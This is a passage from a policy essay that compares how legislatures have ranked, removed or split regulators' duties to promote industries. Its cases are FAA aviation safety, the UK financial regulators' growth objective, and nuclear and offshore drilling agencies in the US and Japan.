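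As a result, people drew very different limits from the same studies. In March 2007, eleven former directors of the Service used them to argue for removing all snowmobiles and running more snowcoaches. The biologists recommended no more traffic than in recent winters. The Service first proposed 720 snowmobiles a day and then chose 540, which it presented as a response to the biologists. In 2009 it said that 318 was well within the limits its biologists had recommended.

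The Service's noise ratings also changed. In 2005–06, with an average of 256 snowmobiles a day, monitors recorded noise that the Service classed as major. In 2009, it predicted no more than moderate noise under a daily limit of 318. Fewer snowmobiles can hardly explain all of that improvement.

Politics explains some of these changes, especially the move from a ban to 950 after the 2000 election, but it explains the fall from 540 to 318 less well. The Obama administration issued the final rule, but the Service had proposed it under Bush in November 2008, less than two months after Sullivan's ruling. The court's demand for an explanation seems to have mattered more than the change of president.

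A stricter test would state in advance what to measure, what level is too high, and what happens when a reading exceeds that level. The Service already had the first two for noise. But it treated its thresholds as prompts to consider action, so noise could exceed them winter after winter. If a reading above the threshold had automatically lowered the next winter's traffic limit, the Service could hardly have authorized about twice the traffic that produced that reading.

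Specifying too much in advance would also have been a mistake. A law written in 2000 might well have restricted snowmobiles and left snowcoaches alone, since few people then knew how loud the coaches were. It would have been safer to limit the hours of engine noise, or the amount of benzene in the air, and let the Service decide which vehicles to restrict. The 2013 rule partly does this by counting groups and setting emission standards for both kinds of vehicle. But if monitoring shows a substantial effect that the Service can't otherwise reduce, the Service "may" close roads or parts of the park, so park managers still decide whether to act.

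## Deleting or demoting the duty to promote: aviation and finance

A legislature can delete a regulator's duty to promote or rank it below other duties, rather than use an impairment test to try to limit what the duty can justify. The US Congress came close to deleting the duty for aviation in 1996. In 2023, the UK Parliament told two financial regulators to support growth but made that objective secondary to their existing ones, which include protecting consumers and keeping banks sound.

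### What Congress deleted in 1996

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, oversees airlines and runs air traffic control in the United States. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required it to regulate air commerce in a way that promoted both its development and its safety, and to promote, encourage and develop civil aeronautics.

On May 11, 1996, a fire in the cargo hold of ValuJet Flight 592 brought the plane down in the Florida Everglades and killed all 110 people on board. Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* that critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety. Federico Peña, the Secretary of Transportation, vouched for the airline just after the crash but soon asked Congress to reexamine the FAA's dual mandate.

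The critics had a point, because the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, later partly blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in cargo holds of that kind. The FAA had considered such a rule after an earlier fire and decided the benefits didn't justify the cost. But an agency with no promotion duty could have made the same mistake, because safety regulators also compare costs with benefits.

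Congress acted before the Board issued its report. The *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996* became law on October 9, less than five months after the crash. It put safety and security first among the matters the FAA must consider. It also removed "development" as a goal of regulating air commerce and "promoting" from the phrase about civil aeronautics, but the FAA must still consider "encouraging and developing" civil aeronautics. The same Act renewed the FAA's grants for airport improvement, which also promote aviation.

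The 1996 change essentially ranked safety above a milder duty to promote aviation, though people often describe it as the end of the FAA's dual mandate. In their report on the final text, House and Senate negotiators explained that they didn't intend to change the FAA's organization or functions. They wanted to address a public perception that promoting aviation might conflict with regulating its safety.

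### The 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board (Shepardson 2020, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*). On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing's own employees had done much of the work to certify the design. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it delegate. Since 2009 Boeing has worked under a system called Organization Designation Authorization. The company submits plans showing how the aircraft will meet each safety requirement. The FAA checks some of these plans itself and hands the others to a unit inside Boeing, where employees known as authorized representatives decide on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies.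 The FAA used to appoint such employees individually, but under the new system Boeing chose them and continued to pay them.

In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee found "inherent conflicts of interest" in the relationship between Boeing and the FAA, and several cases in which authorized representatives failed to pass on information that might have made the plane safer. In 2016, for example, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing but didn't relay them to the FAA, and the design didn't change enough.

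Boeing also did not disclose an important test result. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, while federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. The committee called Boeing's silence inexcusable but acknowledged that no rule had required the company to share the result.

Democratic staff wrote the report, and its criticism of the FAA fitted their party's general case for stronger oversight. But the failures it describes are specific, and most have little to do with the words Congress deleted in 1996. Authorized representatives could keep quiet about a problem whether or not the FAA had a duty to promote aviation. The FAA depended on Boeing for information and engineering labor, and lacked the budget to do without either.

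Congress had also asked for more delegation. A law enacted on October 5, 2018, 24 days before the first crash, directed the FAA to work towards using it fully. The FAA therefore relied on Boeing's staff at least partly because Congress wanted it to. Congress had made safety the highest priority in one law but pressed for faster certification in another.

Fatal accidents on US airlines became much rarer in the two decades after the 1996 change. The new wording may have helped, but nobody can say how much, because airlines were also fitting better warning systems and sharing safety data with the FAA in those years.

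Congress's next reform, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, dealt with delegation directly. It requires the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer selects for its certification unit and bars the company from interfering with that employee's work. Manufacturers must disclose information about safety-critical systems such as MCAS. For certain new features, the FAA must also review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the remaining checks. If these rules had applied in 2012, Boeing would have found it much harder to keep the simulator result from the FAA.

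The 2020 law kept delegation, and the FAA still uses it. In 2019 the agency took over Boeing's final inspection of each new MAX before delivery, a separate job from approving the design. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA tightened its supervision again and capped production of the plane. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegation for three years, and that September it let the company resume some of the final inspections, alternating weeks with the FAA.

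### The launch office

One FAA office, the Office of Commercial Space Transportation, still has an explicit duty to promote. It licenses private rocket launches, joined the FAA in 1995, and works under a separate statute that the 1996 change didn't affect. That statute requires the Secretary of Transportation, who acts through the office, to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches and to protect public safety and property.

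The office still enforces its licenses despite its duty to promote the industry. In September 2024 the FAA proposed fining SpaceX, by far the largest launch company, $633,009 for alleged license violations. Another part of the statute limits the office more than the promotion duty does. Since 2004 Congress has largely barred it from making rules to protect the people on board, who instead have to be told the risks and consent to them. Congress has extended this ban several times, most recently to January 2028. An executive order of August 2025 also directed the Secretary to speed up licensing and to remove or shorten environmental reviews. Deleting the word "promote" from the launch statute would leave both the ban and the order in place.

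### What "secondary" means in the British statute

Britain has tried deleting a promotional duty in finance. Before and during the 2008 crisis, its single financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority, had to consider the UK's competitive position as a financial center. Critics thought this had encouraged lax supervision, and Parliament dropped the requirement when it abolished the Authority. Two bodies replaced it in 2013. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) focuses on how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, focuses on whether banks and insurers are sound.

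Ten years later, Parliament brought competitiveness back with the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* (2023), which directs both regulators to help the British economy compete abroad, especially in financial services, and grow over the medium to long term. The old Authority already had to consider competitiveness, and sustainable growth was among the principles its successors were supposed to weigh. The 2023 Act turned these considerations into goals the regulators must try to advance. The Global City's *Regulating for growth*, which presents the financial industry's case, overstates the change by describing it as the first time the regulators had license to consider growth.

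The Act makes the new objective secondary by attaching it to work the regulators are already doing. The FCA must advance at least one of its operational objectives, which are to protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition. In doing so it must also, "so far as reasonably possible", advance competitiveness and growth, so it can't make a rule that serves growth alone. The growth objective is also "subject to aligning with relevant international standards", which should stop Britain from attracting banks by ignoring standards that other countries follow.

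The duty covers the regulators' general functions, such as making rules and setting policy, but not individual decisions. A payments company therefore can't demand a license on the grounds that its business would help the economy. The PRA also has an older secondary objective, to facilitate competition, and the Act doesn't rank the two secondary objectives.

This is clearer than anything in the Organic Act, but it isn't an absolute ranking. The regulators have to advance a primary objective, and the Act doesn't require them to advance it as far as they can. Suppose the FCA could adopt any one of these invented rules, and that every pound of cost to firms is a pound of lost growth:

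| Rule | Consumer losses prevented each year | Cost to firms each year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | £100 million | £80 million | £20 million |
| Moderate | £90 million | £30 million | £60 million |
| Light | £20 million | £5 million | £15 million |

If consumer protection ranked absolutely above growth, the FCA would have to choose the strict rule. But all three rules protect consumers to some extent, so a regulator under heavy pressure to support growth could argue for the light one. The ranking doesn't settle the choice, mainly because the consumer objective calls for an "appropriate" degree of protection and the FCA decides what is appropriate. The secondary duty can help by giving the FCA a reason to prefer the moderate rule to the strict one, but it can do harm if the FCA changes its idea of "appropriate" to suit whoever is asking for growth. In *Our secondary objective*,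 the FCA describes looking at the effects on growth as it works towards its primary objectives. This is a fair account of the law, but it doesn't settle how much protection to give up.

### How a secondary duty gains force

Parliament ranked growth second but gave it its own reporting requirement. The 2023 Act required each regulator to send the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, two reports, a year apart, on how it had advanced the growth objective. Each report had to explain how the regulator had embedded the objective in its "operations, processes and decision-making". The FCA submitted its second, the *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective report 2024/25*, in July 2025. The regulators cover their primary objectives together in their ordinary annual reports. In the multitask model, an extra report makes one task more visible than the others, so the regulator is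 likely to put more effort into it.

The Treasury can also apply pressure more directly. It sends regulators recommendations about government policy, which since 2023 can cover how to carry out the growth duty. It can also order a regulator to review any rule that has been in force for at least a year, set the scope of the review, and require an outside reviewer it has approved. The regulator must then report whether the rule advances growth as well as its primary objectives. However, if the Treasury uses the Act to make a regulator write rules on some subject, it may specify what the rules must cover but not what they say.

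In November 2024 Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, sent both regulators new letters that put growth at the center of their work. In a speech that day, she argued that the rules made after 2008 had gone too far in trying to eliminate risk. The prime minister also asked regulators across the economy for ideas to support growth. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, replied in January 2025 with dozens of proposals and asked the government to say clearly how much failure it would tolerate. The request was sensible because if the FCA lets more risky firms into the market, some of them will fail, and ministers who wanted the growth may still blame the FCA.

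The regulators have made real changes since the Act came into force:

- In October 2023 they removed a cap on bankers' bonuses, and two years later they shortened the time that senior bankers must wait for their bonuses.
- In 2024 the FCA relaxed the rules for companies listing on the London stock market. It acknowledged that investors would face more risk and said that this better suited an economy that needed growth.
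- In January 2025 the PRA delayed new international rules on bank capital until 2027, because it was unclear what the United States would do. It mentioned competitiveness among its reasons.

The secondary objective only partly explains these changes. A government-backed review had already recommended looser listing rules in 2021, for example, and ministers had announced the end of the bonus cap in 2022. But the objective gave the regulators a legal reason to go along with what ministers wanted.

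Many in Parliament and the industry thought the changes were too small. A House of Lords committee's 2025 report on the regulators' progress, *Growing Pains: Clarity and Culture Change Required*, found a culture of risk aversion, slow licensing decisions and too little clarity about what success would look like. The committee then challenged the Treasury's reply, though it welcomed some first steps (A&O Shearman, *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response to report on growth*, 2025). An editorial in the financial publication GlobalCapital, *FCA and PRA’s growth objective is not fit for purpose*, called the objective badly thought out and said the government should clarify or scrap it. The government had already decided on further reform by the time the Lords debated the committee's findings in March 2026 (Hansard, *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective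 (FSR Committee Report)*, 2026).

That reform is the Financial Services and Markets Bill, introduced in May 2026. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Delivering The Leeds Reforms (And More)* (2026), growth would remain a secondary objective, but the regulators would have to publish a separate report on it at least once a year. They would also have to decide license applications faster and publish a long-term strategy at least every five years. They now have to consider the Treasury's letters whenever they make rules. Under the Bill, they would instead consider them when writing or revising the strategy. They would no longer have to cite the letters in routine work, but ministers would gain a say over the strategy that guides that work.

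The Bill also removes some of the regulators' accountability duties. *Peers round on Labour for 'eliminating' financial watchdog oversight* (Norman, 2026) reports that Baroness Noakes, who chairs the Lords committee, complained in June that the Bill stripped out the requirement for regulators to explain their actions to parliamentary committees. She thought the change might be unintended but wrote that it made her committee's work "ineffective". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expected most of the existing transparency requirements to survive. If Noakes is right, the regulators would report to the Treasury more often on growth but answer less to Parliament on other matters. The Lords have since passed the Bill, which was before the House of Commons in late November, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* page (2026).

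The regulators aren't waiting for it. In October Katharine Braddick, the PRA's new head, set out her plans for its next decade, which Norman (2026) called a £2bn shake-up in *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul*. Mondaq reports that a separate measure, the Regulating for Growth Bill, is intended to strengthen the growth duty on key regulators in other fields.

On paper, the FAA puts safety above everything else and the British regulators put growth second. In both countries, how legislators and ministers supervised the agencies seems to have mattered more than how the duties were ranked. Congress kept asking the FAA for quicker certification and didn't pay for enough engineers to make it less dependent on Boeing. The Treasury keeps asking the FCA and the PRA what they have done for growth. To keep a low-ranked duty low in practice, a drafter would at least have to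 require equally prominent reports on the duties above it.

### The cost of caution

Some people think that weakening a promotion duty is a mistake, because a regulator without one has little reason to notice the burden its caution imposes. Kingman and Vadera (2026) make a broad version of this case about British regulation in *Taming Leviathan*. They argue that governments face constant pressure to add rules, and that the rules accumulate because their costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services and never appear in a ministry's budget. They cite survey figures in which the smallest firms spend about eighteen times as long on compliance, per employee, as medium-sized ones. Both have chaired large insurance companies, so they know these costs well but also have an interest in reducing them.

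License applications illustrate the problem. A company that gives up waiting and opens in another country does not show up in the British regulators' figures. Salem and Borley (2026) argue in an opinion piece, *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*, that the wait troubles such firms more than the rules do. They also accuse the regulators of making their own statistics look better, because the main deadline runs only from the day an application is "complete", and the regulator decides when that is. The law sets a longer limit for incomplete applications, but the FCA says it can treat one without the minimum information as never received, which would presumably avoid that limit too. Stricter deadlines might therefore lead regulators to call more applications "incomplete" as well as to decide faster.

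This also suggests that a growth duty does little to reduce excessive caution. The FCA has had one since 2023, and these applicants still complain about the queue. Kingman and Vadera put more weight on measurement. They want the government to estimate the full cost of its rules within a year and hold the total flat, and they want a stronger body at the center of government, with an outside chair, to oversee this work. These changes would not require the safety regulator itself to promote the industry.

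An agency without a duty to promote can also weigh the harm caused by caution, at least when that harm is the kind it exists to prevent. In 2005 the FAA decided not to make parents buy a separate seat for children under two, who may fly on an adult's lap. A child is safer strapped into its own seat. But the FAA expected some families to drive rather than pay the extra fare, and driving is so much more dangerous than flying that more people would probably have died. The FAA could decide this on safety grounds alone because it was weighing deaths against deaths. If the requirement had only made holidays more expensive or kept a new airline from starting, a duty to put safety first would have given the FAA much less reason to count that harm.

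## Splitting promotion and restraint into separate bodies: nuclear power and offshore drilling

The United States separated promotion from restraint in nuclear power in 1974 and in offshore drilling in 2010 and 2011. Japan did the same in nuclear power in 2012. Each split followed public anger at an agency that seemed too close to its industry, and governments have since reversed at least part of each.

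### Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and protect the public from the plants' hazards. In 1956 a group led by the utility Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes, near Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that it didn't have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there "without public hazard".

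The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, describes what happened next in its own history. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the AEC was still reviewing the application. The commissioners voted three to one to approve construction and added the word "conditional" to the permit. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor a copy of the panel's report.

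The commissioners took safety seriously, but according to the NRC's history, AEC officials found it easier to assume that someone would resolve the safety questions than that companies would build reactors. This fits the multitask model, since new reactors are easier to notice than unanswered safety questions. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy added to the pressure by threatening to make the AEC build plants itself if private firms held back.

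The Detroit permit angered the same committee, and its staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would have trouble recruiting qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead gave the safeguards panel a basis in law, made its reports on license applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. Senator Clinton Anderson got these reforms past the AEC by attaching them to a bill the agency badly wanted, which insured reactor owners against the cost of a major accident.

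A later dispute, over emergency cooling systems, did the AEC more damage. These systems are meant to flood a reactor's core with water if the normal coolant escapes. After small-scale tests of such a system failed, the AEC rushed out interim rules in June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Critics called the rules vague, and some scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared their doubts.

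The AEC hoped to settle the matter with public hearings, which began in early 1972. They took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one. Meanwhile, front-page stories revealed how much the AEC's own experts disagreed. According to the NRC's history, such disputes obscured the AEC's stricter actions, including requirements that its regulatory staff had imposed over the industry's protests.

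James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, tried to change the AEC without a new law. He told an industry audience not to expect the agency to fight the industry's political and commercial battles, and described the AEC as "a referee serving the public interest". Many environmentalists liked the speech, but the disputes continued.

By 1974, according to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. Critics hoped the split would produce a stricter regulator, while President Nixon, facing an energy crisis after the Arab oil embargo, asked Congress for an agency that could license plants faster.

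The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave research and promotion to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, and its staff continued the same licensing and rulemaking. The main change was that five commissioners with no reactor program to promote now had the final say on safety.

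### What Three Mile Island revealed

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and about half of one reactor's core melted, though very little radiation escaped. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the NRC as well as the plant.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island quoted one of the NRC's own commissioners, who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". Kemeny's commission concluded that some of the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" had survived the split, and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Its evidence included the following:

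- If a safety problem affected many plants, NRC staff could label it "generic" and license a plant without solving it. Some of these problems stayed unsolved for years.
- The NRC did not systematically check whether older plants should meet newer safety standards.
- In 1975 the NRC considered requiring extra instruments to help operators diagnose an accident, but industry opposition delayed the requirement.
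- Shortly before the accident, the reactor's principal inspector completed an inspection by reading company records and interviewing employees, without physically examining any equipment.

Some of the NRC's failings did not come from a wish to promote nuclear power. The Kemeny Commission also found that the NRC's offices shared little information and that its commissioners were unsure of their own role. Both problems could occur in an agency with only one purpose. The NRC was also four years old and had inherited much of its staff from the AEC.

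Still, Kemeny's commission considered attitudes the basic problem and doubted that technical fixes would solve it. It wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the NRC, who could reorganize the agency and bring in new people. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chair more power. In response to the accident, the NRC tightened training and testing for operators, assigned at least two resident inspectors to each site, and created an office to study problems at operating plants. The accident seems to have changed the agency's daily work more than the split had.

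### The complaint that the NRC became too strict

The nuclear industry and its supporters have long made the opposite complaint, that the NRC is too cautious. President Trump adopted this complaint in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He wrote that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed, while only two of those authorized since have entered commercial operation. He blamed long reviews, hourly fees and an agency that tried to protect people from "the most remote risks" without considering the downsides of its caution.

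The comparison leaves out the fall in demand. Utilities ordered no new plants for years after 1978 and canceled many planned ones. In the nine years after August 1980, the NRC granted full-power licenses to more than 40 reactors, most of which had received construction permits in the mid-1970s. It couldn't authorize new reactors without applications, although costly regulation may be one reason utilities didn't apply.

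Licensing times and costs give the complaint some support. NuScale, an Oregon company, spent more than $500 million preparing its small reactor design for NRC review. The NRC completed its technical review in August 2020, after about three and a half years, but did not formally certify the design until January 2023. But construction delayed the two reactors in Trump's comparison, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, more than licensing did. The NRC licensed them in about four years, by February 2012, and their owners then took more than a decade to finish them, at a total cost of over $30 billion.

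The NRC could also be lenient with an existing plant. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely to spare the owner expense. An agency can therefore be slow to approve new reactors, because they may bring it blame, and reluctant to close old ones, because a shutdown immediately costs the owner money.

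### Promotion returns to the NRC

Congress responded to the complaints in July 2024 with the ADVANCE Act. According to the NRC's lawyers, the act gave the agency a year to revise its mission statement to specify that its licensing is "efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

Christopher Hanson, then the NRC's chair, argued that this left the 1974 split intact. Hanson (2025), in *Chair Hanson’s Views on SECY-24-0083*, pointed out that an early draft of the bill would have amended the 1974 Act, but Congress changed only the mission statement. He also thought that telling an agency not to limit an activity unnecessarily was different from telling the agency to promote it.

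Hanson's colleagues preferred bolder wording. Under the mission statement the NRC (2025) adopted that January, the agency protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, "for the benefit of society and the environment". Hanson had considered the phrase about benefit redundant, because the law lets the NRC judge whether a reactor is safe but not whether it is good for society in other ways. The old statement did not mention deployment (World Nuclear News, *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*).

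Trump's order went further than the Act it cited. It could not amend the 1974 Act, but it made "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission and required the agency to consider economic and national-security benefits as well as safety. The NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months, and because its hourly fees are capped, it loses income if a review drags on. The order also called for cutting staff and rewriting the NRC's rules, including reconsidering its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk.

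The president also changed who runs the agency. In June 2025 he fired Hanson, the first NRC commissioner ever fired by a president, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Another commissioner resigned the next month. Nearly a dozen NRC experts and industry officials told Axios (2025) that the public could lose confidence in the agency if politics seemed to outweigh expertise. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reported that by February 2026 Trump had replaced the chair and the White House was reviewing all of the NRC's draft rules. Whether Congress can prevent such firings depends on how the Supreme Court reads the president's power to remove officials.

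The NRC issued a series of new rules in 2026. According to the NRC, one of them, Part 53, spares companies with unconventional reactor designs from seeking exemptions from rules written for water-cooled reactors. Congress had called for such a framework in 2019, so the change did not originate with Trump's order.

In October the agency finished a rule on contested hearings, in which opponents of a license argue their case. It now aims to complete most hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months, partly by starting them before its staff finish their technical review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). A November rule limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose doubts the AEC overrode in 1956, to novel and safety-significant issues. The committee's current chairman supports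 the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

Many of the most important rules are still unfinished. Trump had demanded final rules by November 2026, but in September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed more than a dozen with final dates in 2027, including those on radiation protection and reactor oversight.

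The NRC already works faster. The NRC (2026) says that it renewed one plant's license in under twelve months, a record, and gave a construction permit to TerraPower, which had applied in March 2024. Nobody can yet tell whether this speed has made reactors less safe, because serious accidents are so rare that a few years without one would prove little.

Some safety decisions have moved to the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's promotional work. In 2025 it started a program to get at least three test reactors running by July 4, 2026. The ten companies it chose needed the department's authorization but no NRC license (American Nuclear Society, *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects*, 2025). Michigan Public (2026) reported that the department also cut its security and environmental requirements for experimental reactors. The department later announced that it had met its target. Like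 the AEC, it was both promoting reactors and deciding what was safe enough, and it had a deadline to meet.

The Energy Department has long approved reactors at its own laboratories, and test reactors are mostly small. But its decisions can now affect commercial plants too. A rule the NRC completed in October 2026 lets companies use an earlier authorization from the Energy Department or the Department of War to support an application for a commercial license. Trump's order directs the NRC to review only new risks, not those the other departments have addressed.

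Trump's order also mentions the electricity that AI will need. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) object that AI companies' demand for power is pressuring regulators to drop established radiation standards without a tested replacement. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends the 1954 framework, which made the AEC the single federal regulator, as a lesson for governing AI itself. The article credits that framework with generations of safe innovation. But the AEC no longer existed for most of that time, because both sides of the nuclear debate had concluded that one agency shouldn't both promote and regulate the industry.

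### The offshore drilling agency

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected billions of dollars a year from them. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and releasing millions of barrels of oil.

President Obama appointed a national commission, which reported in January 2011. It blamed the blowout on mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and concluded that MMS had lacked the authority, resources and expertise to prevent them. It also thought revenue had long taken priority over safety at MMS. An Interior review in 2010 had found one inspector for every 54 offshore facilities in the Gulf, compared with one for every five in the Pacific region.

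Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the split in May 2010, before the commission reported. Revenue collection went to a new office under a different assistant secretary. In 2011 the rest of the old agency became the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leases and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which handled inspections and enforcement. The commission had wanted a more independent safety agency, whose director would serve a fixed term. Instead, the heads of both bureaus answered to the same assistant secretary.

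Carrigan, who studied agencies with competing mandates, doubts that mixed purposes caused this disaster. He argues that MMS already kept revenue collection and offshore regulation in separate divisions, so the revenue staff had little influence over inspectors. In his view, the agency favored drilling largely because elected officials wanted more domestic oil, which a reorganization would not change. His argument is weaker for leasing, because the division that regulated drilling also leased the seabed.

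Later audits suggest that the split alone did little to improve enforcement. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the safety bureau still used investigation and enforcement procedures from before the spill. A further internal reorganization had weakened the bureau's oversight of environmental compliance. The bureaus also struggled to recruit and keep engineers, whom oil companies could pay more.

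In 2016 the safety bureau tightened its rules for controlling wells and for blowout preventers, which are supposed to seal a well in an emergency. It relaxed some of these rules in 2019 and tightened them again in 2023. Both revisions followed a change of president, while the bureau's structure hardly changed.

### Merging the offshore bureaus again

In April 2026 Interior announced that it would recombine the two bureaus. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the department expected greater efficiency and faster permits. Secretary Doug Burgum completed the merger on July 10 with an order, the Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. He reversed only the part of the split that divided leasing from safety, and left revenue collection in its separate office to avoid conflicts of interest.

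Burgum wrote that the root causes of the 2010 disaster were mainly companies' operational failures, not MMS's organization. That fairly describes the blowout, but a safety regulator's job is to catch such failures, and the national commission had found that MMS couldn't. E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* reports that the commission and Interior's own reviews recommended separating safety enforcement from lease sales.

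Burgum had a better argument about duplication. The bureaus had separate managers, computer systems and support staff, although they worked on overlapping problems and shared offices in several cities. But he gave no estimate of the savings. In Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), energy lawyer Jim Noe attributes the merger to a long-discussed effort to improve efficiency, not to oil industry pressure. The industry's early reactions were largely positive, according to Offshore's *US Department of Interior to place BSEE, BOEM under new Marine Minerals*.

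Existing safety rules remain in force, and the new agency's director must report on improvements to inspections within a year. But *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators warned the merger could weaken oversight. Democrats in Congress have asked the GAO to examine it. According to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office, the administration also wants to cut the bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent while adding the leasing of critical minerals to their work. There are almost 12,000 inspections of oil and gas structures to carry out each year, so losing inspectors could matter more than the merger itself.

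### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) promoted nuclear power, and from 2001 it also housed the main safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. Officials routinely moved between promotional and regulatory posts. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

A parliamentary inquiry chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima accident "manmade" in July 2012 and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power. The safety agency and the company had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cause a total loss of power, but the agency did not make the company act. In the 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, had asked power companies to help explain why plants need not prepare for a long blackout.

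This is stronger evidence of capture than Kemeny found in the United States, because the companies helped write the reasons for not regulating them. It also suggests that moving the safety agency out of METI would not have been enough, since the Nuclear Safety Commission was already outside the ministry.

Japan replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. The authority is attached to the environment ministry, which can't overrule the commissioners' safety decisions. Most of the original staff came from the old safety agency. To stop them from looking to METI for their next job, the law barred them from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, with exceptions in the first five years. In 2014 the authority gained more specialists by absorbing a technical support organization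 with several hundred employees.

The authority began applying new safety standards in July 2013. By the end of 2025 it had approved 18 reactors, 14 of which had restarted. Japan had 54 before the accident. The authority formally refused a reactor for the first time in November 2024, when the owner of Tsuruga 2 couldn't rule out an active fault beneath it. In January 2026 it halted its review of the Hamaoka plant after the owner disclosed that it might have manipulated earthquake data. Owners have scrapped many reactors without putting them through the review, so the small number of refusals doesn't show that the authority is lenient.

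Some reviews have been slow. Tomari 3, on Hokkaido, waited twelve years for approval, partly because its owner had trouble showing that nearby faults were inactive. Supporters of nuclear power have complained about such delays, much as Trump complained about the NRC.

In 2023 parliament moved the decision on how long reactors may run back to METI. Under the reforms after Fukushima, a reactor could run for 40 years, plus up to 20 more if the authority approved. Parliament put this limit into an electricity law that METI administers, and METI can now exclude time a reactor spent shut for safety reviews or because of court orders. A reactor shut for ten years for these reasons could run until 70 years after it first started. The authority still reviews each reactor's safety at least every ten years once it has run for 30, and can stop an unsafe one.

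The authority had said in 2020 that how long to use reactors was a question of energy policy. This is reasonable, because a reactor doesn't suddenly become unsafe at 60 years. But Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist and one of the five commissioners, voted against the change in February 2023, objecting that no new scientific finding justified it and that it would not make reactors safer. The authority's staff, led by a METI veteran, had also discussed the plan privately with METI officials before the commissioners took it up in public.

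### What a split changes, and what it costs

| | US nuclear power | US offshore drilling | Japanese nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the split | Act of Congress, 1974 | Interior Secretary's orders, 2010–11 | Act of parliament, 2012 |
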